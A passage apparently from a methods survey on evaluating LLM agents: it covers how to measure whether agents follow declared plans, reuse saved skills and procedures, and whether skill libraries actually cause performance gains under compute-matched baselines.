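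The agent then worked in an ordinary loop where it could still see the plan, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A rule-based checker counted the plan as preserved if the agent's actions matched every executable step in the declared order, with any number of other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
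| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 preserved 49.6% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as preserved only if the agent carries out every step. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time gets through four steps 41% of the time and seven steps 21% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's decline on ALFWorld, from 36.7% to 21.4%, is about what a constant rate of missed steps would produce, but Gemma-4's is much steeper.

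The checker may also be too strict on sequential plans, because it compares the actions with the original list even though this mode allows revisions. DeepSeek-V4 chose this mode for most ALFWorld tasks. But on Mind2Web it followed its predefined plans, which it isn't supposed to revise, only 29.0% of the time, so revision can't fully explain the mismatches.

To validate the checker, two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, for a kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. It therefore agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about whether an agent followed a loosely worded plan. Labelling single actions is far easier. When two people checked the phase labels for 320 actions in Liu and colleagues'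 study, the kappa for all three sets of labels was 0.99.

Oota and colleagues score adherence, the extent to which the agent completes its plan, separately from order. A language model applies their rubric:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | The agent completed all or nearly all important units, and the trajectory shows it |
| 2 | It followed most of the plan but omitted or only partly completed at least one meaningful unit |
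| 1 | It followed a small part of the plan and skipped, abandoned or replaced several important units |
| 0 | It did not meaningfully follow the plan |

The judge ignores whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded. If the agent replans explicitly, the judge uses the new plan. Gemma-4 judged the other two models and DeepSeek-V4 judged Gemma-4, so no model graded its own runs. But the human check covered only the rule-based checker, so how well the judge agrees with people is unknown.

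Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each mode, in which the harness gives the agent the plan's steps. On ALFWorld, agents completed 79–85% of the steps in hierarchical plans and 86–93% in predefined ones. They completed 100% of the steps in sequential plans but solved only 55–66% of the tasks. An executor that can rewrite the remaining steps after every observation will nearly always complete its latest plan, so the tester should also report completion of the original plan.

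These executors also raised success. DeepSeek-V4 solved 48% of ALFWorld tasks when the plan was only shown to it and 92% with the search executor. This comparison favors the search executor because it tried more than three plans per task on average and kept the most promising result. The hierarchical executor reached 84% without competing attempts, though it generally used more tokens than the ordinary loop. Enforcing a plan seems to help, but in these runs the harness, rather than the model, keeps the steps in order.

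### Changing the plan to see what else changes

The obvious experiment is to delete the plan and see whether the agent acts differently. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show how this can go wrong. They chose moments in customer-service and office tasks when an agent had two useful records to look up, A and B, in either order. They then gave it a plan that put A first, a plan that put B first, or no plan. In the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna chose A at these rates:

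| Plan | Chose A |
| --- | --- |
| A first | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| B first | 0.3% |

Deleting the A-first plan changes the rate by only 6 points, which makes the plan look almost irrelevant. Replacing it with the B-first plan changes the rate by 91 points. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

p(A first) − p(B first) = [p(A first) − p(none)] + [p(none) − p(B first)],

or 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6 before rounding the rates. The first bracket is small because the agent would probably have chosen A anyway. Even that default was fragile. In a separate set of retail tasks, reversing the list of records took Luna's rate of choosing A without a plan from 96.7% to zero. A tester who wants to know whether a plan matters should therefore ask for something the agent wouldn't do by default.

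The experiment shows that agents respond to plans, but it does not show that they need a plan's whole structure. In the retail and airline tasks, a single sentence naming the priority had nearly as strong an effect, at 87 to 100 points. Control over the first lookup also did not reliably improve results. Li and colleagues found no clear difference in success with and without a plan in complete retail and airline tasks.

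The plans in that study came from the experimenters, but the same method works on a plan the agent has declared. In the expense task, the tester stops the agent just after it writes its plan, changes one unit and lets it continue:

| Change | What should happen if the plan governs the work |
| --- | --- |
| Corrupt: use the exchange rate for the last day of the month instead of each receipt's date | The dates in the lookups change |
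| Reorder: process hotels before flights instead of after | The agent opens the hotel receipts first |
| Remove: delete the check against the card statement | The agent no longer opens the statement |

When the tester changes one line of the plan, the other parts should stay roughly the same. If a change to the exchange-rate line also changes how the agent searches the mailbox, the two parts are less separate than they appear in the plan. The tester should check the action that matches the changed line rather than the final answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) found that the answer usually stayed the same when a step of a model's reasoning was contradicted. This doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the step, because a model that already knows a fact can recover from a false premise.

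Agents vary from run to run, so each change needs a control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a suitable design for changes to single actions. It restores the environment to an earlier state, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action. To test a plan this way, a researcher would change a plan unit instead and compare those runs with runs that restart from the same point with the plan intact.

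Another control tests whether any extra text would have helped. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared task-specific plans with shuffled words from the company's policy, matched for length. The real plans raised success by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4. Their content evidently mattered, but shuffled words are a weak control. Comparing the real plans with coherent plans for the wrong task would show whether the agent needs these particular steps or just readable guidance.

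Deleting a plan partway through a run is harder, because the agent may have repeated parts of it in its later reasoning. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) replayed the same trajectories with and without the exchange that contained the plan and compared the model's internal states. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference shrank about fourfold between the first and second actions after the plan, while in Qwen3 it grew over time. The smaller difference in Llama doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the replayed text could have reintroduced it. A tester who removes a plan must therefore also remove later restatements of it and make the same cuts in the control runs.

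### Adaptation and neglect

Liu and colleagues found cases that suggest an agent can do better by departing from a plan. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, although only 4 to 16 per model remained after they allowed for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept revising its patch to satisfy that test. Skipping the reproduction phase worked better in those cases, though they suspect that some models had seen the solutions in training.

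Users seem to complain far more about agents departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, than about agents failing to adapt when circumstances change. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports, counted 763 reports of the first problem and 35 of the second. These figures don't show how often either happens, because a user is unlikely to report a departure that worked.

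The tester can tell adaptation from neglect by looking at what happened just before the agent departed from its plan. Skipping currency conversion is sensible if the agent has just read the receipts and found them all in euros, leaving nothing to convert, but it is neglect if one receipt is in dollars. An open revision that cites the reason is helpful evidence, though an agent can invent a reason afterwards. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* has the judge ask what triggered a new plan and whether the reason was justified.

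A more reliable check is to remove the agent's reason for skipping the step and run the task again. The tester changes one euro receipt to dollars and leaves everything else alone. An agent that was adapting will now convert the amount, while one that was neglecting the step will skip it again. The all-euro version can also reveal an agent that follows its plan too rigidly, because that agent will look up exchange rates even when no receipt needs converting.

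## Letting the agent save procedures and counting how often it uses them

To test whether an agent reuses the parts of tasks it carries out, a tester can let it save procedures, give it tasks that repeat the same work, and count how often it calls the saved procedures. The count is easy to misread because an agent can call a saved procedure many times within a single task.

### How SkillCraft works

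*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, March 2026) tests this in detail with 126 tasks in 21 families, nearly all built on public web services that supply facts about subjects such as cat breeds, cocktails or earthquakes. Each family has three easy tasks, two medium ones and one hard one. Harder tasks have more entities and need more calls for each one. An easy task might ask for three facts about each of three cat breeds, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 calls. Medium tasks take 4 × 4 = 16 calls and hard ones 5 × 5 = 25. The agent writes its results to a file and passes if the file earns at least 90% of the available points, which are mostly given for complete and accurate fields.

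In base mode, the agent calls the web services one at a time. In skill mode, it gets four more operations. *Save* stores a Python script with a name, a description and a list of inputs. *List* shows the saved scripts, *get* retrieves one, and *execute* runs one with new inputs. On a cocktail task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved a script called process_cocktail_complete and then ran it for the Margarita, the Mojito and three other drinks.

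A verifier rejects any script with a syntax error when the agent tries to save it, reports the error if a script crashes, and warns the agent if a script finishes but its result lacks expected fields. The agent can then repair the script or go back to ordinary calls.

The instructions for skill mode tell the agent to create a skill early and run it for every item, and describe this as worthwhile for three or more items. Every task has at least three items, so the number of saved skills partly measures how well the agent follows instructions.

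Chen and colleagues report the execution rate, which is the share of skill runs that succeed, and the average number of times the agent runs each saved skill. They also compare success and token use between the two modes:

| Model | Execution rate | Uses per skill | Success, base → skill mode | Tokens per task, base → skill mode | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 3.8 | 87% → 90% | 1.23M → 0.26M | −79% |
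| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 3.4 | 94% → 96% | 1.36M → 0.40M | −71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 3.9 | 86% → 92% | 0.66M → 0.30M | −54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 4.8 | 60% → 69% | 1.04M → 0.53M | −49% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91% | 3.7 | 72% → 86% | 0.78M → 0.48M | −39% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100% | 3.2 | 93% → 94% | 0.42M → 0.38M | −11% |

GLM-4.7 solved 17 more tasks in skill mode. GPT-5.2 solved 5 more and Claude 2 more, which could easily be chance. MiniMax's skills never failed, but they saved only 11% of its tokens because it already used few. In skill mode, it used about as many tokens as Claude. The size of a saving therefore depends as much on how many tokens the agent wasted before as on how good its skills are.

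### Reuse, or a loop?

A programmer who needs the same facts about five cocktails writes a loop. The number of uses per skill looks very much like the number of times round that loop:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entities in the task | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Uses per skill, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Uses per skill, GLM-4.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Uses per skill, GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
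| Uses per skill, Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

(One caption gives the numbers of entities as 3, 5 and 7, but the sample tasks contain 3, 4 and 5.)

The skills are also stored in a file in each task's own workspace, and the separate transfer experiment had to copy that file across. So in the main experiment, agents seem mostly to have saved a script and run it within the same task. This is some evidence that the script is a general part, since it has to work for a Negroni as well as a Margarita. But a script used in only one task doesn't count as direct reuse.

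An agent can use fewer tokens by writing a loop that calls its tools, even if it doesn't keep the loop for reuse. When an agent calls tools one at a time, every result passes through the model, which copies the relevant parts into the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that code can pass results directly between tools and show the model only what it needs. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, letting the model call tools from code, which doesn't require a skill library, reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

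One experiment in SkillCraft comes close to separating the two effects. On 48 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues had agents write scripts with all the values written into the code, and discard each one after running it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, success | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tokens | GPT-5.2, success | GPT-5.2, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base mode | 98% | 1.72M | 94% | 1.18M |
| Saved skills | 90% | 0.34M | 90% | 0.26M |
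| Throwaway scripts | 96% | 0.16M | 85% | 0.06M |

The throwaway scripts used less than half as many tokens as the saved skills, so most of the token savings in the main results could come from moving work into code. The reported number of uses is 3.1 for the throwaway scripts, compared with 3.7 and 3.5 for the saved skills, so a tester shouldn't treat this number as a measure of reuse.

### What the averages leave out

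The token figures cover only tasks that the agent solved in both modes. This avoids comparing a finished task with an abandoned one, but it also leaves out the tokens an agent uses when its skills go wrong and it fails the task. On the hard cocktail task, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried three times to create a working skill, gave up, and failed the task after using 1.14 million tokens, which its average excludes. Claude solved the same task with 213,000.

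Suppose an agent uses 1 million tokens on each of ten tasks in base mode. In skill mode, it solves six of them with 0.4 million tokens each, but broken skills cause it to use 1.5 million on each of the other four, which it fails. The reported saving, which counts only the solved tasks, is 60%. Over all ten tasks, the total falls from 10 million to 8.4 million, a saving of 16%.

Other figures in the study are inconsistent. Claude's execution rate is 81% overall but between 98% and 100% at every level of difficulty, and Gemini's overall figure of 3.9 uses per skill is higher than its figure at any level. The overall and per-level numbers must cover different runs or use different counting rules. The average base-mode totals for GPT-5.2 and Claude also exceed the stated limit of 1 million input and 150,000 output tokens per task. These problems don't undermine the finding that scripts save a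 lot of tokens, but small differences between models aren't worth interpreting.

Chen and colleagues also argue that skill use goes with general ability. Execution rate correlates with success at 0.65, and model strength correlates with token savings at 0.53. With only eight models, the 95% intervals run from about −0.1 to 0.9 and from about −0.3 to 0.9, so either correlation could be zero. Even a well-established correlation might only mean that models good at programming both write better scripts and solve more tasks.

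Using a skill less often can be the better decision. On an easy cat-breed task, Claude judged that nine calls didn't justify writing a skill, so it made them directly and used 762,000 tokens. DeepSeek would rank higher on a count of skill calls, but the skill it wrote left out two required fields, so it had to repair the results and used 1.5 million tokens.

### Moving skills to other tasks and other models

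The transfer experiment is better evidence of reuse. The agent first solved tasks at one level of difficulty and saved its skills. It then worked on tasks in the same families with a library it could use but not change. Its prompt described every skill in the library.

| Skills written on → used on | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tokens | Gemini 3 Pro, tasks solved | Gemini 3 Pro, tokens |
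| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy → hard | 20 → 21 of 21 | −19% | 16 → 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Hard → easy | 60 → 60 of 63 | −35% | 55 → 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Hard → hard | 20 → 20 of 21 | −76% | 16 → 21 of 21 | −42% |

In the last condition, agents reapply the skills to the same hard tasks according to the table's caption, but to different hard tasks in the same family according to the study's text. The caption is more likely to be right, because each family has only one hard task.

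If so, Claude saved 76% when it repeated a task but only 19% when it moved from easy tasks to hard ones. A likely reason is that a script written for three calls per entity covers only part of a task that needs five, and the agent couldn't extend it. Gemini saved about the same amount either way, which fits that explanation less well. Still, both models used skills from one task on another, and the skills ran without errors at least 97% of the time. The savings appear to leave out the tokens used to write the skills on the earlier tasks.

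To test transfer between models, Chen and colleagues had four models write skills on eight hard tasks and gave each model's skills to all four. With Claude's skills, every model solved all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the results ranged from 18% fewer tokens to 48% more. The savings also depended on which model used the skills. With Gemini's skills, Claude used 69% fewer tokens, while Gemini itself used only 15% fewer.

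Eight tasks is a small sample, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control simulated robots and carried a library of code and notes from task to task. On the 105 tasks in the hardest family, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one from another model. So an agent may be able to use good components without being able to produce them.

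### When skills call other skills

In the standard version of SkillCraft, a saved script, or skill, can call only basic tools. Chen and colleagues also tried letting skills call other skills, up to ten levels deep. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, below its 87% with no skills, and its token use rose from 0.26 million to 0.60 million. Claude's success rate stayed at 96%, but its token use rose from 0.40 million to 0.63 million.

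In one failure, the agent was compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds with three levels of skills:

1. The lowest skill, get_breed_profile, asked a web service about a breed. For some rare breeds the service had no entry for temperament, so the skill returned a null, meaning an empty value. It finished without an error.
2. The middle skill, analyze_breed_complete, tried to split the temperament into separate words at the commas. A null contains no text to split, so the script crashed.
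3. The top skill, compile_breed_encyclopedia, was running the middle skill for one breed after another. It had no way to handle the crash and failed too.

As with the Danish invoice, the fault is in the interface between two skills. The lowest skill is supposed to provide a temperament but doesn't always have one, and the middle skill assumes that it does.

Without nesting, an agent can inspect a null result and handle that one breed by hand, but when skills are nested, one failure can stop every skill above it. If a top-level skill depends on ten calls that each work 97% of the time, and any failure stops it, it finishes 0.97¹⁰ = 74% of the time. This may be why execution rates in the nested mode often reached 95% to 99% even though fewer tasks succeeded.

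Nesting skills can work if the system repairs them. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that plays Minecraft with skills that call one another. The system records the state of the game before and after each skill runs. When a task fails, it follows the record down from the top skill to find which parts were responsible, then edits the lower skills before the ones that depend on them. It also reorganises the library, for example by merging duplicates, and undoes a change if success on recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

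With GPT-5 mini, this agent made a diamond tool in all six runs. Without the component that finds and repairs faults, it made iron tools in all three runs but never a diamond one. Three runs is a small sample, and removing that component also stops repairs to skills that don't call any others. But the pattern fits the dog-breed failure, since diamond tools come after iron ones and more steps in a row have to work.

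### Counting use over a series of tasks

Other experiments carry the library over from one task to the next, which removes the problem with loops. In *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents work through 20 families of eight or nine office tasks each and update their skills after every task. A skill counts as used if the agent reads or calls it at least once during a task.

| Model | Skills per family | Tasks using a stored skill | Change in success, in points |
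| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | +8.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.50 | 67% | +0.6 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 85% | −6.0 |

The model that used its saved skills most often also had the largest drop in performance. Across all 11 models in the study, the correlation between use and improvement is about −0.2, which is close to none. Zhao and colleagues found that once an agent saves a wrong procedure, it often repeats the mistake in later tasks, and each of those uses still raises the count.

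A small library isn't proof of quality either. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept a compact library and used it often, while the much older GPT-4o built a larger one and used it less. The paper interprets the compact library as a sign that the model combines its experience into general procedures. But GPT-5.3-Codex also kept a compact, heavily used library in SkillFlow, where the model's success fell.

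The same behaviour can look different depending on how skill use is counted. *SkillAny* (2026) reports the share of an agent's steps that call a skill, which ranged from 31% to 56% on websites. One call counts as one step however many browser actions it performs, so larger and more useful skills can lower the score. For example, if an agent does eight of ten actions through a single skill call and the other two by hand, the skill accounts for one step in three but 80% of the actions.

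*FlowEvo* (2026) reports separately how often the agent finds a saved skill and how often running that skill completes the task. On household tasks, a saved program ran directly in 101 of 134 attempts, and 99 of those succeeded. On tasks that involved looking at an object under a lamp, the system found a matching skill in 15 of 18 attempts, but running it never completed the task. Success on those tasks still rose by 28 points, so the skill may have helped as guidance. A single figure for "reuse" would combine completing a task by running a skill with using the skill as guidance.

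Writing a skill also uses tokens and money. The number of uses needed to recover either is the amount spent on writing divided by the amount saved per use. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent-written skill saved about 139,000 tokens per use compared with a human-written one and recovered the tokens spent writing it after roughly three uses. *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found no break-even point for tokens or money on 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, because the agent used more of both with a skill than without one. In the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 27 skills in one harness before attempting the tasks, and its score fell from 77.8% to 4.8%.

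### What to log

*SkillForge* (2026) records each skill call as a separate event linked to the outcome of the task. If the harness just pastes skills into the prompt, a tester can't tell which one the agent relied on. The same kind of log can hold everything else a tester needs for these counts:

| What to log | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each save, with the text of the skill, the task and the tokens spent | How fast the library grows and what it costs | Whether the skills are any use |
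| Separate events for offering, opening and running a skill | Whether the agent overlooks skills or rejects them | Whether an agent that opened written instructions followed them |
| The task and the inputs for each run | How many different tasks a skill serves, as opposed to how many times round a loop | Whether the tasks differ enough to count as transfer |
| The number of uses of every skill, including those with none | Whether a few skills do all the work; one skill with 30 uses and nine with none average 3 | Whether the popular skills help |
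| Errors, and a check of the returned values | How often skills run, and how often they return something usable | Whether the task needed the skill |
| Which skill called which, with the values passed between them | Where a nested failure began | Whether a flat version would have worked |
| Edits to a skill between uses | Direct reuse as opposed to soft reuse | Whether the edits improved it |
| Tokens and results for every task, including failures | The full cost of working with skills | Whether the skills caused a saving, which takes control runs with matched budgets |

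## Finding out whether reuse caused the improvement

Suppose an agent solves 60% of a set of office tasks without a skill library and 70% with one, and its log shows that it opened saved skills often. Reuse may explain the extra ten points, but there are at least three other possible causes:

- More computation. Writing, checking and choosing skills takes extra calls to the model, and some of those calls amount to extra attempts at the task. To test for this, give the agent without a library the same budget of tokens or money, which is called compute matching.
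- Retained context and feedback. An agent that carries a library from task to task often carries its history and the grader's comments too. It may do better on the invoices because it remembers that the grader wants two decimal places, whether or not it saved a skill. The control is an agent that keeps the history and feedback but can't save anything.
- Single-use helpers. Writing a small function first may help with the task in hand, even if no later task ever needs that function. The control is an agent that can write helpers but can't carry them to the next task.

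### Three systems that build libraries

*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) examined three published systems with reported gains of about 9 to 11 percentage points over simpler baselines.

LEGO-Prover turns mathematical proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. One group of processes, the prover, retrieves lemmas (small proved statements used as steps in larger proofs) from a library and writes the formal proof. Meanwhile, another group, the evolver, proves new lemmas and revises old ones. The baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, goes from the English proof to a formal one without a library.

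TroVE answers questions about mathematics and tables by writing short Python programs. It writes 15 programs per question: five from scratch, five that can use functions from its library, and five that each create a new function and use it. It then picks the most common answer. The original baseline wrote only five programs per question, all from scratch.

AgentOptimizer builds its library in advance by adding, revising and deleting Python functions while working on 20 training problems. An agent then gets these functions as tools for 80 test problems. The baseline is the same kind of agent with access to Python but no library.

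### Use and reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues distinguish use from reuse. A lemma that appears in n + 1 proofs has been reused n times, so one that appears in a single proof has been used but not reused. They counted only successful solutions, since reuse in a wrong answer can't explain a better score.

For LEGO-Prover, they checked whether each lemma supplied to the prover appeared in the finished proof, word for word or by name. The table gives the counts of matches by name, summed over three runs.

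| Model | Lemmas supplied | Used in at least one proof | Used in more than one proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |

LEGO-Prover used 346 lemmas by name and reused four of them. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. It states that aᵐⁿ = (aᵐ)ⁿ, the kind of general fact a library should hold. The only lemma whose name appeared in more than two proofs states that 5x + 4 = 5x + 4. The logs released from LEGO-Prover's original experiments show the same pattern, so the switch to other models doesn't explain the low reuse. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already described such collections as single-use libraries.

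LEGO-Prover's creators had also suggested that lemmas help as examples for the model to adapt, which would be soft reuse. To look for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues scored how much of a lemma L survives in a proof P:

soft_use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|.

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other tokens come in between. Here a token is a piece of text between spaces. Suppose the saved text is `total = amount * rate + fee`, which has seven tokens. A later program that contains `total = amount * rate` keeps five of them in order, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71, however much other code surrounds that line.

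The score measures wording rather than meaning. Changing the saved line to `total = amount / rate + fee` gives 6/7, or 0.86, even though the new line does the wrong calculation. Short lemmas also tend to score higher, because a long proof is likely to contain their few tokens somewhere. In one case, a lemma about k¹² scored about 0.7 against a proof that used none of the lemma's proof techniques. A tester therefore needs to compare the scores with those of lemmas the model never saw. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did this with lemmas the system had written but not retrieved, and with unrelated lemmas written by people.

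A task shows soft reuse at a given threshold if its proof and another task's proof both score at least that high for the same lemma. At a threshold of 0.7, soft reuse was within one standard deviation of zero. As the threshold rose, soft reuse reached zero while 30–40% of the solved tasks still showed soft use. For example, one lemma scored 0.96 in a proof about a product of powers of 2 and 3, but it gave a formula for that specific product and was unlikely to apply to another problem.

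This measure would miss heavily paraphrased reuse, so the researchers also used a model that turns text into vectors to compare the meanings of lemmas and proofs. A reused lemma should be close to at least two proofs, but similarity dropped sharply from the closest proof to the next closest. LEGO-Prover's lemmas were evidently each used for only one proof.

The other two systems did reuse their functions directly. AgentOptimizer's functions were mostly generic, with names such as solve_math_problem and evaluate_expression. TroVE's were often trivial and sometimes wrong. For example, its is_cube function checks whether x³ equals x, so it gives the wrong answer for 8, which is a cube.

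### Matching the budgets

The LEGO-Prover paper compared the system with Draft-Sketch-Prove at the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured computation in dollars for commercial models, whose input and output tokens have different prices, and in total tokens for open models. They then reduced the number of LEGO-Prover attempts until it used about as much computation as Draft-Sketch-Prove.

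| Model | LEGO-Prover, full budget | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, matched budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% at $69.9 | 35.9% at $12.1 | 17.5% at $11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% at $125.4 | 23.1% at $22.9 | 23.8% at $22.6 |
| o3-mini | 27.8% at $218.0 | 19.4% at $16.5 | 15.3% at $17.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6% with 109.0M tokens | 20.8% with 7.0M | 15.3% with 6.5M |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% with 242.9M tokens | 8.2% with 40.5M | 15.7% with 38.9M |

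With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse than the baseline at almost six times the cost. With GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3, it led by 6 to 10 percentage points when the budgets differed, but the lead disappeared or reversed when they were equal. The o3-mini and Qwen3 figures come from a tenth of a 244-problem test set. Each problem in that sample is worth about 4 points, so the reversals there amount to roughly one problem.

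Cutting the budget could disadvantage a library that needs time to grow, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. It generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover at every level of spending, although they couldn't afford to run it for long enough with o3-mini.

Llama 3.1 was the exception, because LEGO-Prover stayed ahead even though extra attempts closed over half of the gap. To find out whether reuse explained the remaining lead, the researchers ran a version of LEGO-Prover that could still write and refine lemmas for each problem but not share them between problems. This version solved 30.9% of the problems, compared with 29.0% for the normal version, so reuse across problems can't have caused the lead. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 is better at refining code than at writing it in one go, but they didn't test this.

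Blocking the sharing isolates the effect of reuse particularly well, because the versions with and without sharing do about the same amount of work and both get any benefit of writing helpers. There is therefore little need to match their budgets afterwards.

### When TroVE beat its baseline

Matching TroVE's budget is simpler, because the baseline writes 15 programs instead of five. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that this raised the baseline's score on a set of competition problems from the reported 12% to 24%, above TroVE's reported 20%.

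They also found a mistake in TroVE's code that had lowered its score. The code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners. Suppose the right answer appears twice in every group, and each group also has a different wrong answer that appears three times. The right answer should win with 6 of the 15 votes, but it loses in every group. Fixing this raised TroVE from 22% to 25%, leaving it one point ahead of the baseline, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

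Berlot-Attwell and colleagues later repeated the comparison on more tasks. The table shows some of their results with CodeLlama, the model TroVE originally used, and how many times correct programs used a function from the library. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the counts are totals from three runs.

| Task type | TroVE | 15 programs from scratch | Uses of library functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
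| Precalculus | 20.4% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Counting and probability | 26.9% | 23.6% | 10 |
| Algebra | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0 |
| Number theory | 29.6% | 28.0% | 183 |
| Prealgebra | 32.3% | 32.8% | 128 |
| Questions about tables (TabMWP) | 40.1% | 45.4% | 8,790 |

TroVE's biggest advantage was on precalculus, where it reused no functions, and it did worst relative to the baseline on the tasks where it reused functions thousands of times. The precalculus advantage may come from using three different prompts. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that TroVE produced 4.8 different answers per precalculus problem, compared with 3.4 for the baseline, which makes it more likely that one of them is right. Writing a function and using it immediately in the same program may also have helped, even though the function was never reused.

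With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline scored higher on nine of the ten task types. The exception was again precalculus, where the difference was within the random variation.

### Reuse without a gain

AgentOptimizer differs because its functions did carry over from training problems to test problems, as intended. With GPT-4o, however, it solved 64.2% of geometry problems at a total cost of $11.22, while the baseline solved 66.3% for $1.28. On precalculus, it solved 61.7% for $10.94, against 63.3% for $1.87. The functions probably didn't help because they mostly wrapped standard Python operations that the baseline could already call. Since there was no improvement to explain, the researchers didn't need to match the budgets. Counting reuse alone would have made AgentOptimizer look like the best of the three systems.

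All of these systems and models are old by the standards of late 2026, and several of the models are small. A stronger model might write lemmas general enough to reuse, so we can't tell from these results what current agents do. The results do show that a system can improve its score, build a library and draw on it regularly without benefiting from reuse.

### The same test with newer models

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran a similar test on agents that work on websites. They compared three modules for learning from earlier tasks. Agent Workflow Memory writes down routines in words, Agent Skill Induction writes Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. Agents with these modules could take up to 10 steps per task. An agent without any of them could take up to 15, and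 a simple program removed duplicate text from the web pages that agent read.

The table gives success rates and thousands of tokens per task on the benchmark WebArena, averaged over 655 tasks and three runs.

| System | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8%, 73.6K | 32.7%, 90.2K | 42.1%, 95.5K |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3%, 99.3K | 27.0%, 88.5K | 38.0%, 115.0K |
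| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0%, 107.3K | 29.0%, 99.8K | 40.2%, 125.8K |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3%, 82.6K | 24.6%, 81.0K | 37.0%, 101.9K |

The budgets match only roughly, because the researchers limited steps rather than tokens. With GPT-5.4 mini, the plain agent used more tokens than two of the methods it was compared with. With Gemini, a plain agent that read the full pages and was limited to 10 steps averaged about 41.4%, slightly more than any of the three modules, while using fewer tokens. So the modules showed no gain on those tasks that a bigger budget could explain.

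Some of the saved functions failed because they identified buttons and fields by numbers that the browser software reassigns when the page changes. After a function's first click, the next number it used could belong to a different button. A plain agent avoids this problem because it looks at the page again before every action.

The modules did better on WorkArena, a set of office-software tasks, where ReasoningBank tied with the plain agent at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues caution that tasks in both benchmarks are largely self-contained. Agents that do similar tasks for longer, or on more stable software, might gain more from a library.

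### Keeping the history without the library

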